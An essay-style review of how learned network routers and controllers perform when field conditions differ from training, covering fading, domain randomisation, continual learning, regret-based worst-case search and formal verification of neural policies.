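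The distribution of field conditions may not be fixed if an enemy can respond to the router in use. Suppose that, across ten possible conditions, Router 1 delivers 90 per cent of packets in every one, while Router 2 delivers 98 per cent in nine and 30 per cent in the tenth. If each condition is equally likely, Router 2 is slightly better, averaging 91.2 per cent. If an enemy can cause the tenth condition at will, Router 2 delivers 30 per cent. The frequency of each condition then depends on which router the unit uses, so a single set of frequencies measured beforehand cannot be applied to both.

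Field data about an enemy also goes out of date. A unit might record a month of jamming, retrain its router, and find that the enemy has switched to another method because the old one stopped working. However, engineers can often estimate the enemy's limits. A jammer has only so much power, has to be within range, and gives away its position when it transmits. Engineers can then test the router against the worst jamming within those limits, without guessing which kind the enemy will prefer.

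### Would a good enough simulator solve the problem?

A simulator only has to be accurate about the conditions that change the router's performance. The best Dartmouth model came within about 10 per cent of the measured delivery ratios despite several false assumptions. Newport, Kotz and colleagues (2007) note in a later version of that work, *Experimental Evaluation of Wireless Simulation Assumptions*, that people usually respond to poor simulations by calling for more realism, and they ask how much is enough. Gray and colleagues suggest comparing protocols over a range of values for signal loss. If one protocol performs best across the whole range, a developer can have some confidence in the ranking without knowing the exact value for the field.

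This answer is reasonable for hand-written protocols but weaker for learned ones. Nobody had optimised AODV or ODMRP to score well in the Dartmouth simulator, so they had no particular tendency to benefit from its errors. Training, however, favours policies that do benefit from a simulator's errors. If a simulator makes collisions too rare, for example, a policy that broadcasts freely will earn more reward than it should. A simulator accurate enough to compare existing protocols may therefore not be accurate enough to train a new one.

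More effort and money could still close much of the gap between simulation and the field. An army can record how its units move and how much they transmit, measure its radios, count how many fail, and survey the ground where it trains. With good maps, it can also estimate signal loss in places it hasn't visited, though with larger errors. All of this would make tests more informative, and most of it is worth the expense to avoid discovering problems in combat.

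Measurement cannot establish what an enemy will choose to do or provide enough examples of rare combinations of events. People's responses to the network are also hard to measure. Soldiers who lose contact may climb a hill, resend the message or drive back towards the last place where the radio worked. Their movement and traffic depend partly on how well the router is working, so recordings made with an old router describe how people behaved with that router. The Dartmouth experiment did not capture such responses, because its participants kept walking to random points whether or not their messages got through.

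## How learned routers have performed in new conditions

The third premise of the argument against relying on test scores is that performance can fall when conditions change, and the score does not show by how much. In theory, the loss could be very large or zero. Several research groups have run learned routers in conditions that differed from training. One router completed almost two-thirds fewer messages, while others, including DeepCQ+ in larger and faster networks, kept most of their advantage. All of these tests took place in simulators or emulators, and most changed only one or two conditions at a time.

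### How fading reversed a ranking

The largest loss occurred in the tactical Anglova scenario. Maret and colleagues built a router called GNN-t around a graph neural network, which takes a map of nodes and links as its input. GNN-t gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, and a standard algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight between each pair of nodes. To prevent queues at central nodes, the reward was higher when fewer routes passed through the busiest relay.

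GNN-t achieved this goal for the network as it stood in the first second of the scenario. Its busiest relay carried 84 routes, compared with 90 for the best hand-written method. No router could do better, because one node is the only connection between two outlying nodes and the other 21. Every route between those two groups must pass through that node, and 2 × 21 pairs in two directions make 84 routes.

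Maret and colleagues compared GNN-t with two hand-written routers. ODRb is "omniscient", meaning it receives a complete map of the network, as GNN-t does. OLSRd2, a newer version of OLSR, has to discover the network by exchanging messages, as real radios would. All three ran in an emulator with the nodes fixed where they were in the first second. A message counted as complete if its acknowledgement came back within 20 seconds.

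| Messages per node per second | Router | Completed without fading | Completed with fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GNN-t (learned) | 99% | 35% |
| 1 | ODRb (omniscient) | 99% | 36% |
| 1 | OLSRd2 | 88% | 59% |
| 2 | GNN-t (learned) | 77% | 35% |
| 2 | ODRb (omniscient) | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | OLSRd2 | 75% | 39% |

At one message per second, GNN-t completed 99 per cent of messages without fading and 35 per cent with it, while OLSRd2 completed 88 per cent and 59 per cent. Fading therefore turned GNN-t's lead of 11 percentage points into a deficit of 24. Given these completion rates, OLSRd2 completes more messages overall if fading occurs more than about 31 per cent of the time. At two messages per second, the threshold is 33 per cent.

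Someone who tested only without fading would have chosen GNN-t, and could not have told from its score of 99 per cent that it would fall to 35 per cent with fading. Moving radios generally experience fading, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

The ranking changed again once the nodes moved. Over the first 300 seconds of the scenario, with fading, GNN-t completed 54 per cent of messages and OLSRd2 apparently 45 per cent. A likely reason is that GNN-t was given an up-to-date map without using the network, while OLSRd2 had to learn about each broken link from messages sent over the same poor links. A deployed version of GNN-t would also have to collect its map over those links.

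### Was learning to blame?

ODRb, which involves no learning, lost 63 points to fading, nearly the same as GNN-t. Both routers relied on a table that marked each link as present or absent. A link counted as present if the signal lost no more than 121 decibels along it. Without fading, these links delivered every packet. Fading made some of them lose many packets, but the table still marked them as present, so both routers kept using them.

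OLSRd2 measures the quality of each link instead. Without fading, it completed fewer messages because it sometimes chose short routes that included unreliable links. Its measurements probably helped when fading made many more links unreliable.

In Maret and colleagues' moving scenario, an omniscient router completed 94 per cent of messages without fading and 73 per cent with it. When they lowered the link threshold to 115 decibels, so that only stronger links counted, the router completed 83 per cent with fading, recovering about half of the loss.

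The designers had given both routers an input that could not represent fading, so neither could respond to it. Learning was therefore not the main cause of the problem. Even training GNN-t with fading would not have rewarded it for avoiding weak links, because its reward counted routes through relays and ignored lost packets.

One warning sign came from the neural network's output. Between the first and second seconds of the scenario, the tactical network lost two links and gained one, but GNN-t's link weights changed much more than Maret and colleagues had expected. They concluded that the training needed adjustment. If small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, good results at one moment are weaker evidence of good results at the next.

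Maret and colleagues also describe two earlier methods whose performance did not carry over to Anglova. OLSR-Q, which adjusts OLSR's link costs by Q-learning, worked roughly as intended in a nine-node test network but completed only 83 per cent of messages in Anglova, compared with 88 per cent for OLSRd2. A routing method from fibre-optic networks completed 37 per cent and sometimes took nine hops where three were enough. In a fibre network, a detour can use cables that would otherwise be idle, but in a radio network every extra hop takes time on the shared channel.

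### Training on one network or on many

In *Zero-Shot Generalization in Combinatorial IoBT Optimization using Hybrid GNN-DRL*, Gkelias, Leung and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network design in three ways, which makes the effect of the training conditions easier to isolate. Their policy runs on a central controller for a battlefield network, where drones and sensors generate tasks such as analysing video. The policy decides which tasks to accept, which computer should process each one, and what route the data should take. Each accepted task earns some utility.

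The first version trained on a single fixed network. The second kept the same layout, but the capacities of links and computers changed in every episode. The third trained on a new network each time. All training networks had 10 nodes and 100 tasks. The tests used new networks with 30 nodes and up to 1,500 tasks, and compared each policy with a conventional optimisation program that had up to ten minutes per problem. The table gives each policy's shortfall in utility relative to that program, calculated from the published totals:

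| Training | 100 tasks | 1,500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| One layout, varying capacities | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| New network every episode | 6.4% | 5.4% |

The policy with the most varied training fell short by 5.4 to 6.6 per cent across all task numbers. With 1,500 tasks, varying both the capacities and the layout in training more than halved the shortfall, and almost all of that improvement came from varying the capacities.

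Even the policy trained on a single ten-node network kept 88 per cent of the program's utility on networks three times as large. This is evidence against a strong reading of the third premise, that a policy's performance usually collapses outside its training conditions.

However, the tests were easier than the number of tasks suggests, because Gkelias and colleagues increased the capacity of links and computers in proportion. A network with 15 times as many tasks also had 15 times the capacity. They did this because, with fixed capacity, the best policy would be to reject most tasks, which would not test the method's routing. This is a sensible way to measure how the method scales, but a sudden rise in demand during a battle would not come with extra capacity, and much of the problem would then be deciding which tasks to reject.

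The test networks also connected nodes at random, whereas real radio links depend heavily on distance and terrain. For 750 tasks or more, the optimisation program usually ran out of time, but its solutions were within 2 per cent of the theoretical maximum, so the true shortfalls could be up to about two points larger.

Gkelias and colleagues themselves warn that such policies learn correlations and may not distinguish ordinary congestion from jamming. They write that a sudden change in enemy tactics could cause "catastrophic policy collapse".

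### What domain randomisation can cover

In *domain randomisation*, engineers list the simulator settings that might differ in deployment, choose a range for each, and draw a new combination for every training episode. Memorising one network then earns little reward, so the policy has to either use its inputs to adjust to the current conditions or settle on behaviour that works tolerably in all of them.

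Demirel and colleagues tested the technique on a policy that sets how much data a mobile phone mast packs into each transmission. They trained a general policy on 240,000 varied scenarios and a specialised one on the same number of scenarios with constant heavy traffic. The general policy matched the specialised one under heavy traffic, and they report that it achieved gains over the specialised one of about fourfold with bursty traffic and twofold with mixed traffic. The general policy also achieved about 20 per cent more throughput than the standard hand-written method for users travelling at 100 to 200 km/h, although the fastest users in training moved at 108 km/h.

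The specialised policy also did worse than the hand-written method in a case that should have been easy, with a single phone close to the mast. The channel was excellent, but the policy sent less data than the channel could carry. An improvement in conditions can therefore make a learned controller perform badly.

Demirel and colleagues describe three limits of domain randomisation, one of which is the number of possible combinations of settings. Eleven of the settings they varied had two to five values each, giving about 1.08 million combinations, and the main training run used 1,500 of them, or one in 720. The good results show that a policy does not need to train on every combination, but not which of the untrained combinations would cause trouble.

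A second limit is that carelessly chosen ranges produce physically impossible scenarios. A third is that rewards vary so much between scenarios that training can become unstable. Engineers can reduce this instability by starting with easy conditions and adding variety gradually.

Training on a wide range of conditions also optimises average performance. Suppose a jammer appears in 1 per cent of episodes, and in those episodes one policy's packet delivery rate is 30 percentage points lower than another's. This lowers its average by only 0.3 points, so training will favour it if its delivery rate is half a point higher in the other episodes. Designers can correct this by making the jammer appear more often in training, provided that the simulator includes one.

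### Adding conditions one at a time

Developers may also want a working policy to handle more conditions. In *continual learning*, a policy trains on one scenario after another. The main difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new scenario changes weights that the policy uses for the old ones, so it can lose its earlier abilities.

Park and colleagues reduced forgetting by replaying old data. In each round of training, they mixed examples from the current scenario with an equal number from each earlier scenario. Sampling 10 per cent of the stored data worked about as well as sampling 30 per cent, and better than sampling 5 per cent.

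Park and colleagues trained the policy in only three scenarios, each with 25 nodes. In the first, the nodes moved as a group. In the second, they moved slowly and independently. The third mixed slow and fast nodes and had a radio range of 20 metres, so nodes seldom met. The researchers then tested the policy in 36 scenarios with 100 nodes each. In 15 of these scenarios, nodes moved along a street grid, a pattern absent from training. The researchers compared the policy with a hand-written rule that favours nodes with recent direct or indirect contact with the destination.

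The learned policy had a lower average delay than the hand-written rule in 34 of the 36 scenarios, the same delay in one and a higher delay in one. In the best case, it cut the delay by 78 per cent, from 873 to 194 seconds. Both methods delivered every packet in all but one scenario, where the learned policy delivered 96 per cent and the hand-written rule delivered 95 per cent.

The number of times each packet was forwarded tells a different story. In all 24 scenarios that included fast nodes, the learned policy used fewer transmissions than the hand-written rule. In all 12 where every node was slow, it used at least twice as many. These are some of the worst cases, with the results after Park and colleagues adjusted the policy:

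| Slow nodes only | Hand-written rule | Learned policy | Learned policy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement, 20 m range | 27 | 120 | 10 |
| Random movement, 50 m range | 26 | 59 | 31 |
| Street grid, 20 m range | 27 | 584 | 7 |
| Street grid, 50 m range | 41 | 688 | 17 |

On the street grid with a 20-metre range, the learned policy used 22 times as many transmissions as the hand-written rule and reduced the delay by only 4 per cent, from 8,155 to 7,817 seconds. The simulator assumed that each node had enough bandwidth to send all its packets in a single time step, so the extra transmissions did not hold up other traffic, and the problem did not appear in the delivery ratio or the delay. On the NATO narrowband channel that Berg simulated, forwarding a 500-byte packet 27 times would take about five seconds of transmission time, while forwarding it 584 times would take almost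 two minutes, so a few packets forwarded that often could fill the channel.

Park and colleagues attribute the two worst results at 20 metres to a gap in the training. Training included slow nodes and short radio ranges, but never a sparse network in which every node was slow. The only sparse network in training had nodes of different speeds, and in such networks the policy tended to pass packets to fast nodes, which can carry them a long way. It may have kept passing packets around in networks that had no fast nodes.

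To correct this, they used *fine-tuning*, which continues the training of an existing policy on a small amount of new data. The new data was 2,000 seconds (about half an hour) from the slow network with random movement and a 20-metre range. Fine-tuning cut the transmissions per packet from 120 to 10. It also cut them from 584 to 7 on the street grid, even though the new data included none from a grid.

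Fine-tuning also worsened performance in some conditions. On the street grid with a 50-metre range, the average delay rose by 21 per cent, from 3,706 to 4,492 seconds. The adjusted policy was also less effective in well-connected networks. Because it is in effect a new policy, the original's test scores no longer apply, even for scenarios where the original did well. Forgetting can return if developers do not replay old data during fine-tuning.

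The original policy also did badly when a traffic simulator moved the nodes along the road networks of two real cities. After fine-tuning on 1,000 seconds of data from one of the cities, it delivered a larger share of packets than the hand-written rule in 15 of 18 tests, the same share in two and a smaller share in one. However, it used more transmissions in all 18 tests. In its best test, it delivered 93 per cent of packets, compared with 69 per cent for the rule, but used 27 transmissions per packet, compared with 8.

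Park and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch on the same 1,000 seconds. It delivered fewer packets when they increased the radio range from 100 to 200 metres, even though a longer range should have made the task easier. Fine-tuning therefore needed the varied training beforehand to succeed.

Developers still need to know what has changed when they use either method. Continual learning protects performance only in scenarios that developers have included and kept data from, and fine-tuning requires data from the new conditions or similar ones.

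### Policies that carried over to other networks

Three other recent studies report good results without retraining. In November 2025, Kim and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested how well their routing policy performed when the number of relays changed. With 90 relays in a square of two kilometres by two, policies trained with 45 or 63 relays achieved a total data rate only about 3 per cent lower than a policy trained with 90. The policy also did well when they changed the number of data flows or the number of radio technologies on each node.

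A policy trained with 27 relays lost about 17 per cent, a result the paper's conclusion does not mention. The training network seems to need a minimum size or density, as with DeepCQ+, which needed at least 12 nodes in training. Developers who could not run the larger network would not know whether their training network met that minimum.

Kim and colleagues' good results with moving relays also depended on fresh information. In the main tests, each node updated its decisions every second. When nodes kept the same route for 100 or 200 seconds, the data rate fell almost linearly under one of the two movement models, then recovered with each update. In a busy or jammed network, nodes may be unable to exchange information often enough to prevent these drops.

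Karacelebi, Sahin and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of network sizes in *Learning Ad Hoc Network Dynamics via Graph-Structured World Models*. Their policy chooses cluster heads, the nodes that manage traffic for others nearby, but does not route packets itself. They trained a neural network to predict how a simulated radio network would develop, then trained the policy on those predictions. They trained the policy on networks of 50 nodes and ran it without retraining in 26 other scenarios with 30 to 1,000 nodes. On average, 96.9 per cent of working nodes could reach a cluster head.

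In the 50-node training scenario, the learned policy connected only 82 per cent of nodes to a cluster head. The generalisation gap was therefore negative, at about −15 percentage points, meaning that the policy did better in the new scenarios. Those scenarios were probably easier by this measure, which makes the result weaker evidence of robustness. Four of the five hand-written methods connected 99.8 per cent of nodes in the 50-node scenario, but their networks lasted between 429 and 473 steps before connectivity fell below half. The learned policy's network lasted all 501 steps. Karacelebi and colleagues describe accepting lower connectivity for a longer-lasting network as a deliberate trade-off. Whether it is a good one depends on the mission, because a node with an urgent message could be among the 18 per cent without a cluster head.

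Chen, Lin and Arora (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Stabilizing Near-Shortest Path Routing*, test their policy and also give conditions under which a policy will work on new networks. Their policy scores each neighbour and sends the packet to the one with the best score. The main condition is that the scores rank the neighbours in the same order as the true lengths of the remaining paths. If this holds for every node in every network of a certain type, and the neural network has learned the scoring rule, the policy is optimal for all of those networks, even if its training data came from just one.

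Chen and colleagues found that the condition holds for almost all nodes in networks scattered at random over a flat area. They trained policies on data from three nodes of one well-chosen network and tested them on networks of 27 to 216 nodes. When the only input was distance to the destination, the policy matched greedy forwarding, a hand-written rule that picks the neighbour closest to the destination. Adding a second input, which measures how long a detour through a node would be, raised the policy's accuracy in finding near-shortest paths by up to 12 per cent over greedy forwarding.

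In their networks, any two nodes within a fixed range of each other had a link, and the policy ignored lost packets. A hill could break the condition, because the neighbour closest to the destination might have no route to it. Engineers could check the condition in a new area by taking a map of working links from an exercise there and counting how often the scores rank the neighbours correctly. They would learn more about the area this way than from more runs on flat ground.

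These studies support the third premise, including its claim about the score. GNN-t completed 99 per cent of messages in its training layout but lost 64 percentage points when conditions changed, while the cluster-head policy scored only moderately in its training scenario and much better elsewhere. Large losses were not typical, however, and several policies still beat their hand-written competitors after the change.

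### Do hand-written protocols cope any better?

Hand-written protocols also perform worse when conditions change. ODRb lost as much performance to fading as GNN-t did, and OLSRd2 completed a third fewer messages. In the Dartmouth trial, moving from shelves to a field reversed the ranking of two protocols that involved no learning. A defender of learned routers could fairly say that the third premise applies to every router and that it is unreasonable to hold it against only learned ones.

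*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) disputes this.

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* compares controllers that decide how much computing capacity to give an online service. One controller was trained on a randomly varying workload, using the same algorithm as DeepCQ+. It never breached the required service level when the workload was constant, periodic or steadily rising, but it averaged 13.7 breaches with bursty traffic and 19.1 with sudden spikes. A controller trained with a second algorithm averaged 8.1 breaches with bursty traffic but used more computing capacity. The paper calls this extra capacity a "transfer tax". It argues that a well-tuned hand-written rule avoids the tax because it is not trained on any workload and so cannot overfit to one.

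That argument is too strong, because engineers also tune rules for particular conditions. ODRb's threshold of 121 decibels suited a channel without fading and failed when fading began, which is much the same problem as overfitting. Both rules and neural networks can fit the details of their test conditions, although a rule with one or two adjustable numbers can do so far less than a network with thousands of weights.

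The two routers differed more clearly in how they could be repaired. Maret and colleagues could trace the omniscient router's losses to one threshold, explain why it was wrong and change it. Park and colleagues could also explain their policy's worst results, but they had to retrain the policy to correct them, and delay then rose in another scenario.

Some learned policies are simple enough to narrow this difference. Chen and colleagues found that two linear formulas closely approximate their policy, one for when some neighbour is closer to the destination and one for when none is. An engineer can read and check these formulas much as they would a hand-written rule, but cannot do the same with GNN-t's three layers of 64 units.

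The choice between two routers depends more on how well each performs in the new conditions than on how much performance each has lost. A learned router that falls from 95 to 80 per cent is still better than a hand-written one that stays at 70. By this standard, Park and colleagues' policy is the better choice for networks with fast nodes, and the hand-written rule is safer for those with slow nodes on a crowded channel.

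## Looking for failures before deployment

Maret and colleagues exposed GNN-t's weakness by switching on fading, and Park and colleagues exposed their policy's weakness by testing it in sparse networks of slow nodes. Both teams had to think of the conditions to test themselves. Developers can rely less on such foresight if they test random conditions, have a program search for damaging ones, or prove mathematically how the policy behaves over a whole range of inputs.

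Random runs can miss a rare failure, as most random tests of Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid did. A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next, so if performance gets gradually worse near the failure, the search may reach it in far fewer runs. But the developer cannot learn from the search how often the failure will occur in use. If the search finds no failure, the developer cannot apply the zero-failure formula, because the runs were neither random nor independent.

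A proof covers every input in the stated range, including ones nobody would have thought to try. However, it usually concerns a single decision by the policy, not whether the packet arrives.

### Searching for avoidable failures

A search program needs a number to aim for, and the lowest possible delivery ratio is an obvious choice. These invented results show why it is a poor one:

| Scenario | Router delivers | Best alternative delivers | Regret |
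|---|---|---|---|
| A ridge cuts off the destination | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| A jammer is close to the sender | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| Links are steady and traffic is light | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

The lowest delivery ratio occurs at the ridge, where no router could have done better. Searching for the highest regret instead finds the jammer, where a better router would have delivered another 35 per cent of the packets.

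*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a search tool built on this idea. The paper applies it to three learned controllers: Pensieve, which controls video streaming; Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet; and a load balancer, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

REGUARD's outer search is itself a reinforcement learning program. At each step, it observes the controller's current situation and sets the next network conditions, such as the bandwidth, loss and delay on Sage's link. It can therefore let the controller speed up and then cut the bandwidth. Its reward is the controller's regret. The operator defines which conditions are feasible, for example by setting a maximum packet loss or rate of change.

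Calculating regret also requires the score of the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for every scenario. REGUARD instead runs several hand-written algorithms under the same conditions and uses the best result. For Sage, these are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, three established congestion control algorithms. Each runs in its own copy of the emulated network, so its packets do not affect the others, and the link changes at the same moment in every copy. If Sage scores 0.3 and the three algorithms score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the measured regret is 0.5.

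Pensieve is compared with a program that is given the bandwidth for the next few video segments and tries every possible sequence of picture qualities. Pensieve does not have that information, so some of its measured regret may come from lack of foresight rather than bad decisions. Comparing a router with an omniscient one such as ODRb would have the same problem.

### What the search guarantees

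Hè and colleagues prove a guarantee about the scenario that the search returns. Their proof implies that

measured gap ≤ worst avoidable gap ≤ measured gap + ε + δ

The left side holds because the best hand-written algorithm cannot beat the best possible policy, so the measured gap is never larger than the avoidable loss. On the right side, ε is how far the gap in the scenario found by the outer search falls short of the largest gap the search could have measured, and δ is how far the best hand-written algorithm falls short of the best possible policy in the true worst scenario. If the measured gap is 40 points, ε is 5 and δ is 10, the worst avoidable gap is between 40 and 55 points.

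In practice, nobody knows ε or δ. Hè and colleagues state that the guarantee is conditional and that they do not claim a reinforcement learning search will always come within a given ε of the best result. A small measured gap is therefore only weak evidence that the controller is sound, although a large one is solid evidence of a fault.

The choice of comparison algorithms matters for the same reason. If a tester searched for faults in DeepCQ+ by comparing it only with CQ+, the jammer close to the sender might produce no measured regret, because both routers treat missing ACKs as failed deliveries. A crude protocol that sends one copy and ignores missing ACKs would do better in that scenario, so including it would expose the fault.

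### What REGUARD found

Hè and colleagues report that, in the scenarios REGUARD found, Sage lost an average of 63.8 per cent of the achievable performance, compared with 1.7 per cent under normal conditions. The load balancer lost an average of 43.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent. They measured the gap between Pensieve's performance and the achievable performance on a logarithmic scale. When converted to a linear scale, the gap was more than 5,000 times as large as under normal conditions.

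In one scenario, with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 per cent lower than BBR's. Another scenario showed how Sage loses so much throughput. When the bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its limit on data in transit from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier level. BBR also cut back sharply, but it returned to half its earlier level within 50 milliseconds.

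The load balancer had a different fault. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, it sent 76 per cent of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 per cent normally, even though at least one fast server was idle 98 per cent of the time. An average score under normal workloads would barely have shown this fault.

Directed search did not always find worse failures than random testing. For Pensieve, random conditions exposed a far larger gap than any of three earlier directed methods did. For Sage, random conditions produced an average loss of 40.7 per cent, second only to REGUARD. Random testing across the full range of feasible conditions takes little effort and is worth doing first, and a developer who then runs a directed search should check that it finds worse failures than the random tests did.

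### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD also uses the failures to correct the controller. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the algorithm that did best in the same scenario, and labels the states in which the controller was too cautious or too aggressive. It then derives rules from these labels and sets their thresholds from normal operation.

One of Sage's rules applies when packet loss has just risen sharply and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth, but delays are short. Short delays suggest that the queues are not full, so the rule makes Sage send slightly faster than it otherwise would. For the load balancer, the rules temporarily exclude some servers, and the neural network picks the one it ranks highest from the rest. The rules do not change the controller's weights, and the controller acts as usual when no rule applies.

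In the hardest scenarios, the rules from the first round closed 85 per cent of Pensieve's gap, 80 per cent of Sage's and 79 per cent of the load balancer's. Hè and colleagues then ran the search again on the protected controllers and derived new rules from all the failures found so far. The average loss the search found in Sage fell from 63.8 per cent to 15.3 per cent after the first round and 3.8 per cent after the second, and a third round made almost no difference.

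The rules also slightly reduced the gaps under normal conditions. Retraining the controllers on hard scenarios tended to widen them, and in the worst case it made Sage's gap under normal conditions about 15 times larger. This is a strong argument for correcting a working policy with external rules instead of retraining it.

The rules were less effective against some failures that REGUARD had not found itself. On scenarios from one of the other search methods, they closed only 22 per cent of Pensieve's gap and 36 per cent of the load balancer's. Sage's remaining loss of 3.8 per cent includes only what the same search could still find using the same three comparison algorithms.

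If such rules were applied to a router, its score would have to count deliveries across the whole network, because one node's extra transmissions on a shared radio channel directly delay its neighbours. Sage's score left out fairness between senders, so a rule that makes Sage send faster could take capacity from others without lowering the score.

### How a solver proves something about a neural network

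A search can find failures, but proving that none exist requires formal verification, which is only sometimes able to do so. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and an output that must not occur, and a program called a solver looks for an input in that range that produces the forbidden output. The solver may find such an input, which the engineer can then study, or prove that there is none.

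One common method passes whole intervals through the neural network. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for the final output. If that range excludes the forbidden output, this proves that no input within the starting intervals can produce it. *Canopy* (2024) certifies the decisions of a learned congestion controller in this way.

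The calculated range may be wider than the true one, because interval arithmetic does not account for how values depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The solver can reduce the error by splitting the input range into smaller pieces and checking each one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which is why the size of the problem matters so much in verification.

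### What whiRL and its successors proved

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used a tool called whiRL 2.0 to check behavior over more than a single decision. Among other systems, they studied Aurora, a learned congestion controller, and wanted to prove that it eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent.

The verification used *k-induction*, which looks for any k consecutive steps, from any starting point, in which the controller fails to do what it should. If none exist, the controller can never fail k steps in a row, however long it runs. Aurora's inputs cover the last ten steps, so the solver must also ensure that consecutive inputs overlap correctly. For excellent conditions, the proof succeeded with k = 2.

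Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, compare two copies of the same policy that receive slightly different inputs. They can then ask, for example, whether a higher measured throughput ever makes Pensieve choose a much lower picture quality. The tools have handled these sizes:

| Study | Controller and size | Result |
|---|---|---|
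| Amir and colleagues | Aurora: 30 inputs, 48 hidden units | Eventually speeds up in excellent conditions (proved in seconds); eventually slows down under heavy loss (4.5 hours) |
| Amir and colleagues | Pensieve | Does not keep requesting the highest quality when all downloads are slow (20 minutes) |
| Zangooei and colleagues | Pensieve: 27,142 or 103,174 parameters | Most questions settled for the middle 60 to 80% of each input's range; many unresolved for the full range |
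| Zangooei and colleagues | Aurora: 9 inputs, three layers of 128 units | Small input changes never reverse its decision within the middle 70% of each range, but can do so in the full range |

The last result shows how much depends on the input range. With nine inputs, the middle 70 per cent of each range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the possible combinations. Those combinations may include most of what happens on an ordinary day, but they exclude every case in which any input is extreme, and unfamiliar conditions are likely to produce extreme inputs.

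Some of the failures were severe. Zangooei and colleagues also checked a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of users in a mobile network. In one lightly loaded state, changing the inputs by 0.001 made it give one group 29 of the 30 available blocks instead of 3.

A solver can also prove that a policy has a fault. DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computer cluster, should wait when no capacity is free. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, however little capacity is left. Earlier work had found individual examples of this, which a developer might have dismissed as rare exceptions.

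They also trained several copies of Aurora until all earned about the same reward, then worked out when each copy failed to slow down under heavy loss. In some copies, the failure depended on how much the loss had varied recently, and in others on how high it was. This supports the argument against relying on test scores, because copies with practically the same training score would fail in different conditions.

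A proof covers only the formal version of a property, which may differ from its description in words. Amir and colleagues describe one Aurora property as slowing down in "poor network conditions". The formal version covers only cases where at least half the traffic fails to get through but delays are close to their minimum. The proof therefore does not cover a network with long queues, where conditions are also poor but delays are high. Engineers can also make mistakes when they encode a property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) traces an error in the whiRL results for Aurora to a wrongly encoded property, and reports that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake.

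### A property for a router

A useful property for DeepCQ+ would be that a node stops unicasting to a neighbour that has been silent for k attempts. DeepCQ+ cannot guarantee this, because the node chooses between unicast and broadcast at random. It could satisfy a weaker property, that after five missed ACKs in a row, the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.5 whenever the silent neighbour is still ranked best.

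To turn this into a question for a solver, an engineer has to translate "five missed ACKs" into the policy's inputs. With λ = 0.2, each miss multiplies the confidence by 0.8, so after five misses it is at most 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, whatever it was before. The inputs for the silent neighbour, C, are then:

| Input for C | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Confidence, c | 0 to 0.33 |
| Change in c since the last observation | −0.25 × c to 0 |
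| Hop estimate, h | 1 to 30 |
| Change in h | 0 |

The limit on the change in c follows from the same update, because losing 20 per cent of the old value is the same as losing 25 per cent of the new one. The hop estimate cannot change without an ACK. All the other inputs, including those for the other neighbours, may take any value, even in combinations that can never occur, such as one in which another neighbour should rank above C. A proof that the property holds is still valid, but if the property fails, the engineer has to check whether the failure can happen in a real network.

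The forbidden output is a broadcast probability below 0.5. Zangooei and colleagues note that probabilities are hard for current solvers to handle because of softmax, the function that usually produces them. But with only two actions, the broadcast probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the raw score for broadcasting is at least as high as the raw score for unicasting, so a solver can check the scores directly.

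DeepCQ+ is also small, with only a few hundred weights, so a solver could probably settle the question quickly. Many solvers work best with units that compute max(0, x), however, which could complicate this. The original Aurora used a different kind of unit, so Zangooei and colleagues had to analyse a retrained version, and proofs about that version do not apply to the original.

A proof for a single decision would also cover later ones, because C's confidence cannot rise while C stays silent, so the inputs remain within the allowed values. The chance that the node sends ten more packets in a row to C alone would then be at most 0.5¹⁰, about one in 1,000. The result would hold for every radio with the same weights and in any terrain, because terrain, movement and jamming can affect the policy only through its inputs.

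The proof would also depend on the code that updates the tables. It would not apply to radios running the DeepCQ+ paper's pseudocode, which does not lower c after a missed ACK.

No solver is needed to show that CQ+ has this property, because with ε = 0.05 its formula gives a broadcast probability of at least 0.69 when c is 0.33 or less. Comparing two copies could also show whether DeepCQ+, like CQ+, always becomes more likely to broadcast when confidence in the best neighbour falls.

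Even a successful proof would not show that broadcasting is the right response. If a jammer is drowning out C's ACKs, the proof would guarantee the wrong behaviour. An engineer could require fewer broadcasts when all neighbours fall silent at once, but the node may have driven away from all of them. The policy receives identical inputs in both cases, so no property of the policy can require different responses.

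### From one node to a whole network

A commander would prefer a proof that packets arrive. To produce one, a solver needs a model of everything that happens between one decision and the next, including movement, interference and the decisions of the other nodes. A network of 30 nodes has 435 pairs, so if each pair either can or cannot communicate, there are 2⁴³⁵ possible patterns of links (a 131-digit number), and the pattern can change at every step.

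Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory and teams of agents among the open problems in verification. They ask when checking each agent separately is enough to show that the team is safe. Separate checks are enough for the property about silent neighbours, since it concerns only what one node does, but not for a property such as "the channel never overloads", because ten neighbouring nodes could each broadcast at an acceptable rate and together still fill the channel.

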